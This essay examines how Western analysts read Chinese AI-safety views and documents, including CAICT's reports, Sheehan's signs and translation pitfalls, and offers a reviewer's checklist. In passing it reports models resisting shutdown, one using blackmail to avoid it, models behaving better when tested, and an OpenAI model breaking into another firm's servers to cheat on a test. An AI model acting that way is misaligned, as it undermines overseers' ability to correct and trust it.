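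A month earlier, Elmgren and colleagues had written that compliance with the Seoul commitments was "patchy" worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. Both assessments of Zhipu could be right, because a company can publish a framework without finishing the work. But the institute put OpenAI in the same category as Zhipu, so anyone who concludes from this evidence that Zhipu broke its promise has to conclude the same about OpenAI.

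DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they can't have broken them. An analyst can criticise them for not signing, but the fair test of whether they keep their word is the pledge they did sign. That pledge set no deadline, while the Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Outsiders can therefore more easily show that a Seoul signatory missed its deadline than that a Chinese company failed to set a "realistic" risk baseline.

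## Deciding whose views count as Chinese views

Much of what outsiders believe about Chinese attitudes to AI comes from individuals, such as a professor on a panel or a laboratory director talking over dinner, rather than from pledges that companies sign in their own names. Analysts who met different people can honestly report either that "Chinese experts are worried about AI" or that "China isn't worried about AI."

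### A small circle of speakers

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety and drafted a statement on "red lines" for AI. ChinaTalk translated a panel discussion from the same month whose speakers had all attended the dialogue. One speaker, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, advises the State Council and sits on the expert committee that wrote the 2021 Ethical Norms. Another, Zhang Hongjiang, was a founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI and had worked at HP Labs in Silicon Valley in the 1990s.

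Foreigners most easily hear from people in China who know colleagues abroad and go to international meetings. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, American visitors say that some of their most substantive conversations happened in hallways, over meals and in side meetings. People may well speak more freely there. According to DigiChina, officials and academics spoke carefully on the main stage at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, while smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents. But few of the engineers, local officials, lawyers, workers and users who deal with AI every day take part in these conversations.

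A study of published statements can have the same bias. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in Chinese for terms such as 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") and 生存风险 ("existential risk"). They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They gave priority to officials, senior professors, company experts and people likely to advise policymakers.

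They acknowledge that their method is subjective, that they didn't try to describe debates about how likely the risks are, and that they had no access to private discussions. They suggest that others study the general public, investors and civil society groups.

The paper's method would have produced much the same quotations whether one in ten senior Chinese experts feared extreme risks or nine in ten did. An analyst who quotes only the abstract, which says that "experts in both countries expressed concern", leaves out that the body of the paper attributes worries about existential risk to "some influential minority of Chinese scholars".

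The same names also turn up in several sources. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2021 paper from Peking University on the danger of an intelligence explosion. It appears to be the one that Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI wrote with six others, which Logogram discusses at length. Wasil and Durgin also quote Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua individually, then quote a joint statement from the Beijing dialogue that he signed. A reader of all these sources may overestimate how many people they have heard from.

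### Accounts that disagree

*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, March 2026) asks why Chinese people seem so much more optimistic about AI than Westerners. "Doomers" usually means people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, but most of the article is about how people feel about AI in general. It draws on scholars, investors, entrepreneurs and parents, and quotes no AI safety researcher. A section on growing concern mentions Xi's warning that AI must not "spiral out of control".

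Two writers gave opposite impressions of Chinese views that autumn. Liza Lin (2026) told German-speaking readers in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic") that China regards the fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem. Her evidence is about developers who dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy. Eight days later, Thorbecke (2026) described Chinese researchers and policymakers who acknowledged the risks in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* She also cited the official safety framework's warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

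Three weeks earlier, Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, had given a rather different account in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), which relied on an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen put deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first, cyber threats second, and didn't mention extinction. Her two columns are compatible, because it makes sense for a minister responsible for counter-espionage to start with hostile influence and for researchers who test AI agents to start with agents that misbehave.

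*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes different impressions from two visitors to the same July conference in Shanghai. Graylin spoke with laboratory leaders and people close to regulators, and reports that companies treat safety mainly as obeying rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Triolo looked at the institutions that evaluate AI, and quotes a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

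| Account, 2026 | Who spoke | About what | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Scholars, investors, entrepreneurs, parents, poll respondents | AI in general | Optimism |
| Graylin, July | Laboratory leaders, people close to regulators | Safety work | A duty imposed by the state |
| Thorbecke, September | Minister of state security | Threats from AI | Social stability comes first |
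| Lin, September | AI developers | American warnings | Hypocrisy |
| Thorbecke, October | Researchers, policymakers, a safety framework | AI agents out of control | Real danger |

Most of the contradiction disappears once the analyst fills in the middle two columns. Companies and safety researchers still differ about how seriously to take loss of control. Graylin noticed this too, since he adds that the subject is gaining attention in some of China's safety institutions. American companies and safety researchers have the same disagreement.

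### Is China worried about jobs?

Bai Guo, a professor at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times that Chinese consumers were feeling the benefits of AI, while dangers such as unemployment still felt remote. A few weeks later, Sheehan reported in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that worries about AI displacing workers had risen sharply over the previous two years.

Sheehan twice asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each would concern them over the next decade. They ranked jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when jobs came almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

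Only about 12 people took part in the surveys, which Sheehan calls "very unscientific." He warns of selection bias and can't guarantee that the rankings reflect what people really believe. Rankings also don't show how worried anyone is, so jobs could have moved up partly because other risks seemed smaller than before.

Official documents support his conclusion. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, also calls for "employment risk assessments". A national standard soon gave companies general guidance on carrying them out, and in January 2026 the labour ministry promised to issue documents on AI and employment. Two months later, when Sheehan wrote, it had produced nothing concrete.

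Other supporting evidence is weaker. Sheehan passes on a rumour that the vice-premier He Lifeng, who used to run the state planning agency, had commissioned a study of AI and jobs. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* mentions a rumour that the planning agency was commissioning such a study. These could easily be two versions of the same story, so an analyst shouldn't count them as two sources.

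Reassuring articles about AI in the state press can be a sign that people are anxious, but a foreign reader could mistake them for proof that China is calm. In March 2026 the People's Daily explained why AI wasn't stealing people's "rice bowls", the usual Chinese metaphor for a livelihood. Science and Technology Daily published an article whose title Sheehan gives as "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". Sheehan sees both articles as part of an effort to calm people down, which officials would have little reason to make if nobody were anxious.

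Enthusiasm for AI can also be a sign of anxiety. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes ten professionals in their twenties who gathered in a living room near Hangzhou that May to learn how to build websites and apps with AI. Unemployment in their generation was 18.9%, and many like them could barely pay the rent. The commentator Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, thinks the apparent grassroots adoption of AI is closer to "grassroots career panic". A pollster could record the guests as keen users of AI and miss the career worries that an interviewer might uncover.

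Bai and Sheehan disagree less than they seem to, because Bai was explaining how consumers feel about products they already use, while Sheehan asked policy specialists about the next ten years.

### People outsiders seldom ask

Sheehan traces much of the change to a dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan. In June 2024, as Baidu was introducing robotaxis there, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who wasn't seriously hurt, and the dispute became a top trending topic online. Several influential people told Sheehan independently that the episode had led officials to take job losses seriously.

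He also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no trace of it online. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. Chinese workers have no independent unions to speak for them, so a foreign analyst can't ask one whether the strike happened.

Lawyers and arbitrators also deal with AI's harms without using the vocabulary of AI safety. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an employer dismissed someone because AI could now do the job. Chinese law allows some dismissals after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrator ruled this one illegal. A Xinhua commentary explained that such a change has to be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, whereas employers choose to adopt AI.

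Local officials have their own priorities. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor judged this way may welcome an AI company, worry about a protest by taxi drivers, and have no particular opinion about superintelligence.

Even the "company view" usually comes from executives. Several of the people Graylin met argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because laboratories with too little computing power cut corners on testing. That may be true, but a laboratory that wants more chips also has a motive to make that argument. An engineer who runs the tests could tell an outsider how much computing power the tests get.

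### Posts and polls

Social media can fill part of the gap. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao, 2022) summarises a study by Mao and Kristin Shi-Kupfer of posts on WeChat public accounts and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The WeChat authors came mostly from universities, the media or industry, while those on Zhihu were mostly members of the public or individual IT professionals.

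Among the areas where AI is used, the WeChat authors wrote most about healthcare and least about labour, while Zhihu users did the reverse. The WeChat authors were mainly concerned with issues that affect individuals, such as privacy and bias. Zhihu users put more emphasis on society and the future of humanity, and had less trust in companies to regulate themselves.

Sheehan's policy specialists still ranked jobs near the bottom in early 2024, at least two years after Zhihu users had made labour their main subject. The policy community may have been slower than other people to worry about jobs.

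Posts are an imperfect measure of fear, because people also write about what they find entertaining. Mao thinks the interest in humanity's future comes partly from science fiction. Zhihu users also don't represent the whole country, and censors could have deleted some posts before the researchers saw them.

Polls include people who never post online. The New York Times cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people, roughly a thousand per country, between November 2024 and January 2025, so the answers were more than a year old when the article appeared.

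The wording also matters, because someone who expects AI to improve hospitals and put their cousin out of work can still say that the benefits are greater. The 69% is good evidence that Chinese respondents were more positive than Americans about AI overall, but it doesn't show whether they were worried about jobs, let alone what they thought about AI escaping human control.

### What a scientist's words can show

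Logogram sensibly suggests weighing what prominent Chinese scientists say by whether the leadership has reached a clear view. These scientists generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and sometimes a well-known person repeats a message on instruction. But when the leadership is undecided, experts have considerable room to speak, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

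The date of a statement therefore matters. In 2015, two years before the State Council published its AI plan, Huang was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain. A professor who says today that AI must always remain under human control may be just as sincere, but Xi has now said the same thing, so an outsider learns less from hearing it.

Self-censorship affects some subjects more than others. A scientist can warn that superintelligence might escape control without criticising anyone in power, but objecting to police use of facial recognition is much riskier. Public statements therefore tend to make Chinese experts look more concerned about distant dangers than about state surveillance, whatever they say in private. Silence on a risky subject is poor evidence that nobody cares about it. AI Frontiers found that Chinese articles about Western safety essays often avoided the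 subject of Party control too.

Some outsiders make the opposite mistake and assume that Chinese experts don't mean what they say about AI's risks, or don't discuss them at all. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken voiced his "suspicion" that there was "no parallel conversation" about these risks in China. Logogram, which quotes him, relies mostly on Chinese-language material. This includes many speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners.

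Experts with official positions also criticise how China is developing AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee under the industry ministry, who warned that local governments' blind support for new industries could create overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that not every province and city needs to duplicate the same AI projects. Local governments are a fairly safe target, so we can't tell from these remarks how far either man could go in criticising the national leadership.

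Status is another possible motive. Logogram finds it plausible that some experts discuss AI safety largely to place themselves among a global class of farsighted scientists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. One way to check is to look at what their institutions do:

- Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of the best safety research in China.
- Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but his academy has produced relatively little safety research.
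- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned about unreliable AI for years. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

Zhang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he is a good example of why an analyst should record which risk a speaker means. In 2022 he said that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary, by which he meant that neural networks were hard to control. At the time he dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. An analyst who quoted only one of these views could make him look like either a doomer or a sceptic.

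### Translators and go-betweens

Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese individuals by name, all drawn from one website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, which Concordia AI created. Concordia AI wants to reduce AI risk, so it has an obvious reason to translate people who share that concern, and readers can mistake its selection for a cross-section of Chinese opinion. It also participates in the field it describes, having produced a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

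The website's name makes its subject clear, however, and readers shouldn't expect it to include the views of the general public. Concordia AI has also published plenty that complicates a hopeful picture, including material on political content controls. An outsider can trace a published translation back to the Chinese original, which isn't possible with a remark heard at dinner.

Short introductions can also leave out important facts about a person. Fang Binxing feared that machines might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin introduce him as the director of a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, but he is much better known for helping to build the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. His fear may be sincere, but a reader who knew about his work on the firewall would be less likely to assume that China's censors and the people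 there who worry about rogue AI are always different people.

Journalists are intermediaries too. Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, then chose the most interesting parts of what they told him, so his readers get Chinese views after at least two rounds of selection. It helps to compare the choices of intermediaries with different interests, such as Concordia AI and CSET, which translates with American security policy in mind.

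### Reactions to calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that the petition came after an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow down. In the same essay he warned against a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

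The official Chinese response came within two days. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) described a similar rebuke from the commerce ministry. The ministries were responding to an essay that combined a slowdown with chip restrictions, but both headlines present the response as China's answer to a slowdown. The ministries might have responded differently to a proposal that both countries slow down on equal terms.

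*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. The Global Times, a state newspaper, published the article and chose the experts, so their agreement with the ministries adds little evidence about what other specialists thought.

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the official pushback and found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it outright. The difference matters to negotiators because better terms may win over a sceptic. For example, the people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A reliable way to check compliance might change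 their minds.

Company leaders may be harder to persuade. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Even the *Qiushi* essay on the intelligence explosion doesn't call for slowing down.

In autumn 2026, two Chinese ministries attacked an American proposal that included chip controls, some developers called the American alarm hypocritical, and many specialists had doubts but hadn't ruled out a slowdown. This evidence doesn't support the broader claim that Thompson kept hearing from acquaintances in the AI industry, that China won't slow down.

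## Reading one report from start to finish and stating a claim that can be tested

A claim about a single document is much easier to test than one like "China won't slow down", partly because people who repeat that line seldom say whom in China they mean or over what period. CAICT's report on the governance of AI 安全 is a good one to practise on because two well-informed newsletters seem to describe it very differently. In ChinAI, Ding stresses how closely the report follows foreign research. Concordia AI describes a CAICT report that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI but gives it a fairly low priority.

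### Who wrote it, and for whom

The file of CAICT's report contains two titles, one calling it a blue book (蓝皮书) and the other a research report (研究报告). The title gives the year as 2025, but CAICT issued the report in January 2026. A footnote reading "CAICT 2025" could lead readers to the wrong document, because CAICT published another long report on AI 安全 in November 2025.

CAICT names no individual authors in the PDF, but thanks twelve organisations for their help, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and a state-owned bank. According to ChinAI, the report has four authors, with affiliations to CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The first three are closely linked, because CAICT sits under the industry ministry and provides the alliance's secretariat, so only the police ministry is an outsider. An analyst would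 have to find out what its author contributed before drawing conclusions from the police ministry's involvement.

The report is not binding. CAICT wrote it for industry and recommends a framework called 两横三纵 ("two horizontals and three verticals"), in which companies combine management with technical measures when they develop, deploy and use AI. So 治理 in the title largely refers to what companies do themselves. The report is good evidence of what a ministry's think tank advises companies to do, but much weaker evidence of what the ministry will require.

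### CAICT's own list of risks

Ding translates the 安全 in the title as "safety/security". Taibo's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026), apparently a machine translation of a Chinese notice, switches between the two words, saying that technology creates "endogenous safety exposure" and that applications create "new security challenges". CAICT uses 安全 for both, so a reader of the translation would see a distinction that isn't in the Chinese.

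It is safer to keep 安全 in the title and choose an English word passage by passage. Sometimes the report supplies the English itself. Its closing pages use "Safety by design" in the middle of a Chinese sentence and leave the new name of Britain's AI Security Institute in English. Chinese analysts can misread foreign documents too. The report explains the name change as a move from broad concerns to practical applications, which isn't the reason the British government gave.

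CAICT divides the main risks into 内生安全, which arise inside the technology, and 衍生安全, which arise from its use.

| CAICT's category | Risk | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 内生安全 | Contaminated training data | A Tsinghua study put contamination of GPT models' Chinese vocabulary at up to 46.6% |
| 内生安全 | Hallucination | Rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle other media |
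| 内生安全 | Uncontrollable behaviour | OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests |
| 内生安全 | Jailbreaks | Ordinary users can talk a model out of its safeguards |
| 衍生安全 | Misuse and insecure tools | Ollama, a program for running models, left a port open without checking who was connecting |
| 衍生安全 | Emotional dependence | An American couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide |
| 衍生安全 | Discrimination | Job applicants over 40 sued the software company Workday |
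| 衍生安全 | Information pollution | A news platform blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI items in 2024 |

An English-speaking reader would probably file the refusal to shut down under AI safety, the jailbreaks under security and the job applicants under ethics. The report puts the refusal in the same paragraph as hallucination because it treats both as consequences of models becoming more capable.

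The phrase Ding picked out, "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效), comes from an earlier passage on "unknown risks", where CAICT warns of models misjudging situations, value alignment lapses and "even" 技术失控, roughly "technology out of control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, found no definition of 失控 ("out of control") for AI in Chinese publications. It gives the word two possible senses: something stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A faulty customer-service chatbot could fit the first sense.

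The later passage is clearer. Besides the o3 tests, it describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs, and models that behave better when they are being tested. Western safety researchers use these examples when they warn about losing control of AI.

CAICT's categories also help with a more important text, Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which distinguished between 内生 and 衍生 risks. A specialist commenting for DigiChina took this as a sign that Xi might be concerned about flaws in the design of models. That may be right, but six months earlier CAICT had listed poisoned data and hallucination as 内生 risks alongside resistance to shutdown, so Xi's use of the word doesn't show that he had alignment in mind. The speech also contained his first known reference to losing control (失控) of AI specifically, but the specialist thought it still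 unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do.

The phrase "core socialist values", which is prominent in the standard for generative AI, doesn't appear in the CAICT report. Its absence doesn't show that CAICT is indifferent to political content, because CAICT's own safety benchmark tests for 底线红线 ("bottom lines and red lines") and the companies reading the report already know the rules on content.

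### Two newsletters, two reports

The original supports Ding's main point. Only four of the report's 41 footnotes cite Chinese websites or publications. Most of the others cite American and British companies, institutes and researchers, although a few cite English-language papers by Chinese scientists.

The footnotes also show the limits of this evidence. The authors cite the trade magazine Campus Technology for the 84% figure instead of Anthropic. Two of the web links end in a tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses, so somebody probably found those pages through ChatGPT. The authors know foreign work on AI, but an analyst shouldn't assume that they have studied every item they cite. Ding's claim that "Chinese scholars and policymakers" in general are well informed about AI governance abroad goes beyond what one report can show, though his years of translating give him other reasons to think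 so.

Some of Ding's examples aren't in the PDF, because he was working from a slide version. They include a German study of jailbreaks, a hacking tool called KawaiiGPT and a chess game that DeepSeek won by convincing ChatGPT that the rules had changed. Someone who searched only the PDF could wrongly accuse him of making them up.

According to issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, CAICT proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gave the loss of control of artificial general intelligence a "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature.

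This is a summary of a different document:

- Concordia AI's report came out on November 24, 2025, and the one with Ding's "value alignment lapses" in January 2026.
- The November report contains CAICT's tests of 15 coding models. The January report describes the method behind such tests but doesn't give those results.
- CAICT's three-part method for setting priorities isn't in the January report, which doesn't rank loss of control.

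Ding also wrote about the November report in a later issue of ChinAI. He calls it a 40-page PDF, while Concordia AI says it has 58 pages. The January report has 44 numbered pages, so anyone matching the documents by length would probably pair the wrong ones. Matching them by test results is more reliable, since both newsletters give the same risk ratings for the 15 coding models.

The two reports are easy to confuse because Ding translates their titles as "AI Safety/Security Research Report" and "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". An analyst who treated them as one might write that CAICT lists value alignment lapses as a risk but ranks them fairly low. CAICT may well think so, but the analyst would be attributing to one report a ranking that comes from the other.

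"Medium-low" can mislead even when it is cited correctly. It reflects how likely CAICT thought loss of control was in the near future, and the institute also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI's newsletter includes all this, but someone who reads only the summary at the top will miss the call for monitoring. The January report is consistent with the ranking, since its outlook puts AI that surpasses human intelligence in the distant future but says the danger deserves close attention.

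Concordia AI was also surprised that the November report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. The January report mentions the subject several times, though briefly. It gives AI's use in biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate, lists these risks among those covered by OpenAI's safety framework, and describes tests for hidden dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. These mentions are enough to disprove the claim that CAICT's reports ignore the risk.

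### Three claims about the January report

The report supports this claim: "In January 2026, CAICT told Chinese companies that more capable models are harder to control, and cited foreign tests in which models resisted being shut down." Anyone who reads Chinese can check it on pages 12 and 13. The claim specifies the speaker, the audience and the date, but not how worried CAICT is.

The report doesn't support the claim that "CAICT's January 2026 report ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority". The analyst should attribute the ranking to the November report, preferably after reading it in Chinese.

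An analyst would need other evidence to claim that Chinese companies test their models for resistance to shutdown. CAICT recommends that companies carry out red-teaming and tests for hallucination, but it uses a weaker verb, 探索 ("explore"), for tests of whether a model deceives its developers. The organisations it names in that passage are all foreign, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research. This is a hint that Chinese companies were doing little of this work, or at least that CAICT knew of little it could publish. Chinese academics were studying the problem, as CAICT elsewhere cites a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai on models that behave better when they are being tested. To find out whether companies were running such tests, an analyst would need their own test reports, CAICT's results in the "frontier" category of its benchmark, or interviews with engineers.

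### Scoring Sheehan's signs

Claims about where policy is going are harder to check than claims about a text, because the analyst has to say in advance what would count as evidence. Sheehan partly did this in August 2024, when he named some developments that would help show how seriously the Party took frontier risk.

| What Sheehan suggested watching for | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China creates or strengthens institutions for frontier AI safety | CnAISDA launched in February 2025 | Met |
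| A new body plays a role like that of the British and American institutes, which test models | CnAISDA speaks for China abroad, but did no testing of its own as of June 2025 | Partly met |
| Regulators build laboratories' safety tests into rules for developers | According to Zhang Linghan, frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming | No sign yet |

The last score is the least certain because it relies on one specialist's account and on not finding a rule. Sheehan also correctly expected that China wouldn't simply copy the British and American institutes.

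*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to work out what CnAISDA is. The report describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Several members test models themselves, but CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it launched on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris.

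Its name is another reason to print the Chinese. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and 安全 Research Network". In the Chinese name, development comes first and the body is a research network. A reader who knows only the English name could easily picture a more formal organisation with safety as its first concern.

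Singer and colleagues found the body's leaders credible when they said the government supported them, but couldn't establish the exact relationship. They thought the government probably backed it mainly because China wanted a part in international discussions. So although Sheehan's first sign appeared within six months, it is weaker evidence of concern about frontier risk than he might have hoped. A body with the power to test models and delay their release would have been much stronger evidence, since China wouldn't need those powers just to join discussions.

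Singer and colleagues proposed their own test, which was whether the July 2025 World AI Conference would show top leaders engaging seriously with frontier safety and lead to concrete commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary focused on AI safety, and that an action plan contained detailed safety proposals but no clear path to carrying them out. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, lists four winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, among those at the plenary. The officials who spoke there were a vice-mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the state planning agency. Optimists and sceptics could both say the conference had proved them right, because the test didn't specify how senior the officials had to be or what counted as a concrete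 commitment.

Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a session on evaluation, standards and cooperation that CnAISDA organised on July 18. The move from a plenary to a private evening session doesn't necessarily indicate a decline, because people often discuss technical work more freely behind closed doors. The session shows that CnAISDA was still active in the second half of 2026 and interested in evaluation, but it doesn't show that CnAISDA was running tests, so the "partly met" judgement stands.

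China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports the creation that same week of a much larger institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and members including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Sheehan was asking about institutions focused on frontier safety, so this one doesn't count towards the first sign until somebody shows that it works on that, though an analyst who wanted the sign to look stronger might include it.

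Two years after the Third Plenum decision, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). His remarks count against any claim that the system was already complete, though a security minister may have his own ideas about what it should cover.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

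Sheehan offered his signs as things to watch, so it is a little unfair to treat them as forecasts, but they are easy to turn into forecasts. For example: "There is a 30% chance that, by December 31, 2027, a Chinese regulator will require developers to test their most capable models for loss of control or help with weapons before release." The 30% is only an illustration.

The analyst should also say beforehand which documents count, because someone who has predicted new rules will be tempted to treat the next framework as one. A CAC rule or a mandatory national standard would count. A recommended standard would count only if a binding rule made it compulsory, and a CAICT report wouldn't count.

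Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade such predictions. They take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result, so a lower score is better. At 30%, the analyst would score 0.09 if no rule appeared and 0.49 if one did. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A reader can learn very little about an analyst from one prediction, but 20 or 30 would begin to show whether the analyst's readings of Chinese documents are useful.

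An analyst can also test a reading by using it to predict the next document. If CAICT keeps its three-part method and comes to think that loss of control is more likely, a later edition should rate its priority above "medium-low". If the priority stays the same despite that change, low likelihood did not fully explain the original rating.

### What better practice costs

In a set of interviews, fifteen researchers discussed the skills needed for good research on China and the mistakes people make. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, nearly all in Europe. The interviewers found most of them through their own contacts, and the researchers disagreed about a good deal, so their answers are advice from experienced people rather than a consensus.

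Almost all of the researchers thought it important to know Chinese, but they disagreed about how well. Some said that English is enough to learn what other scholars have found, but that original work nearly always requires Chinese. Learning the language takes years, and one researcher admitted to having weaker training in methods as a result. Both skills matter for AI documents. A fluent reader will notice that 技术失控 is vague, while someone trained in methods will ask whether 41 footnotes in one report can show what Chinese policymakers know. Since few people are good at both, it is often easier for two people to work together.

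A second translator costs even less if the analyst chooses the passages carefully. For the January report, that means the sentence on value alignment and the two pages on control, which is perhaps a day's work. The translators shouldn't see each other's versions until both have finished. If one writes "safety" and the other "security", the word needs a gloss. But two translators with the same background may make the same choice, so it helps if one knows the technical subject. The interviewees mostly doubted that an assistant or a machine could make up for a researcher's own weak Chinese, because you need to understand the context even to ask the right questions.

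Recording the search terms, the places searched, the date, and the exact title and version of each document takes only a few minutes. One interviewee skims documents in machine translation but still needs to recognise the important keywords and notice when the English looks wrong. With a written record, someone else can spot a missing keyword. A record would also have kept anyone from confusing CAICT's two reports, and it might have led Ding sooner to the model tests he had missed.

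Fieldwork is the most demanding method. One researcher spent the first six months of a year in China arranging access to people and conducted no interviews in that time. Researchers may also avoid sensitive subjects so that they can return, and the risks are greater for Chinese citizens and people with family in China. Fieldwork reveals mistakes about motives and practice that documents cannot correct, such as assuming that a company runs the tests it describes. It can also lead to new mistakes if everyone the researcher meets belongs to the same small circle.

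Analysts who state uncertainty get less attention. Interviewees said that academics gain more from sounding confident and that public debate about China has little room for nuance. One thought that researchers should be more outspoken, because too many qualifications reduce their influence. Another described an editor who wanted a chapter to be more critical of China than its author thought the evidence justified. It helps to give a clear conclusion and then say what would change it. For example, an analyst could write, "CAICT probably saw loss of control as a distant risk in late 2025, and its next report will show whether it still does." A busy official can read that quickly and will know when to check again.

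### A checklist for somebody else's reading

1. Can you find the Chinese original from the citation, and is it the same document and version?
2. Does the author say who issued it, whom it addresses and whether anyone has to obey it?
3. Is the Chinese printed beside the words on which the argument depends?
4. Would the conclusion survive if 安全 meant "security" instead of "safety", or the other way round?
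5. Do the categories come from the document or from English-language debate?
6. If the author explains a motive, what evidence would point to a different one?
7. Does the evidence about practice concern the same risk as the promise?
8. Whose view is it, and does the conclusion extend it to anybody else?
9. If the author found nothing, where did they look and what did they search for?
10. What would show that the reading is wrong, and by when?
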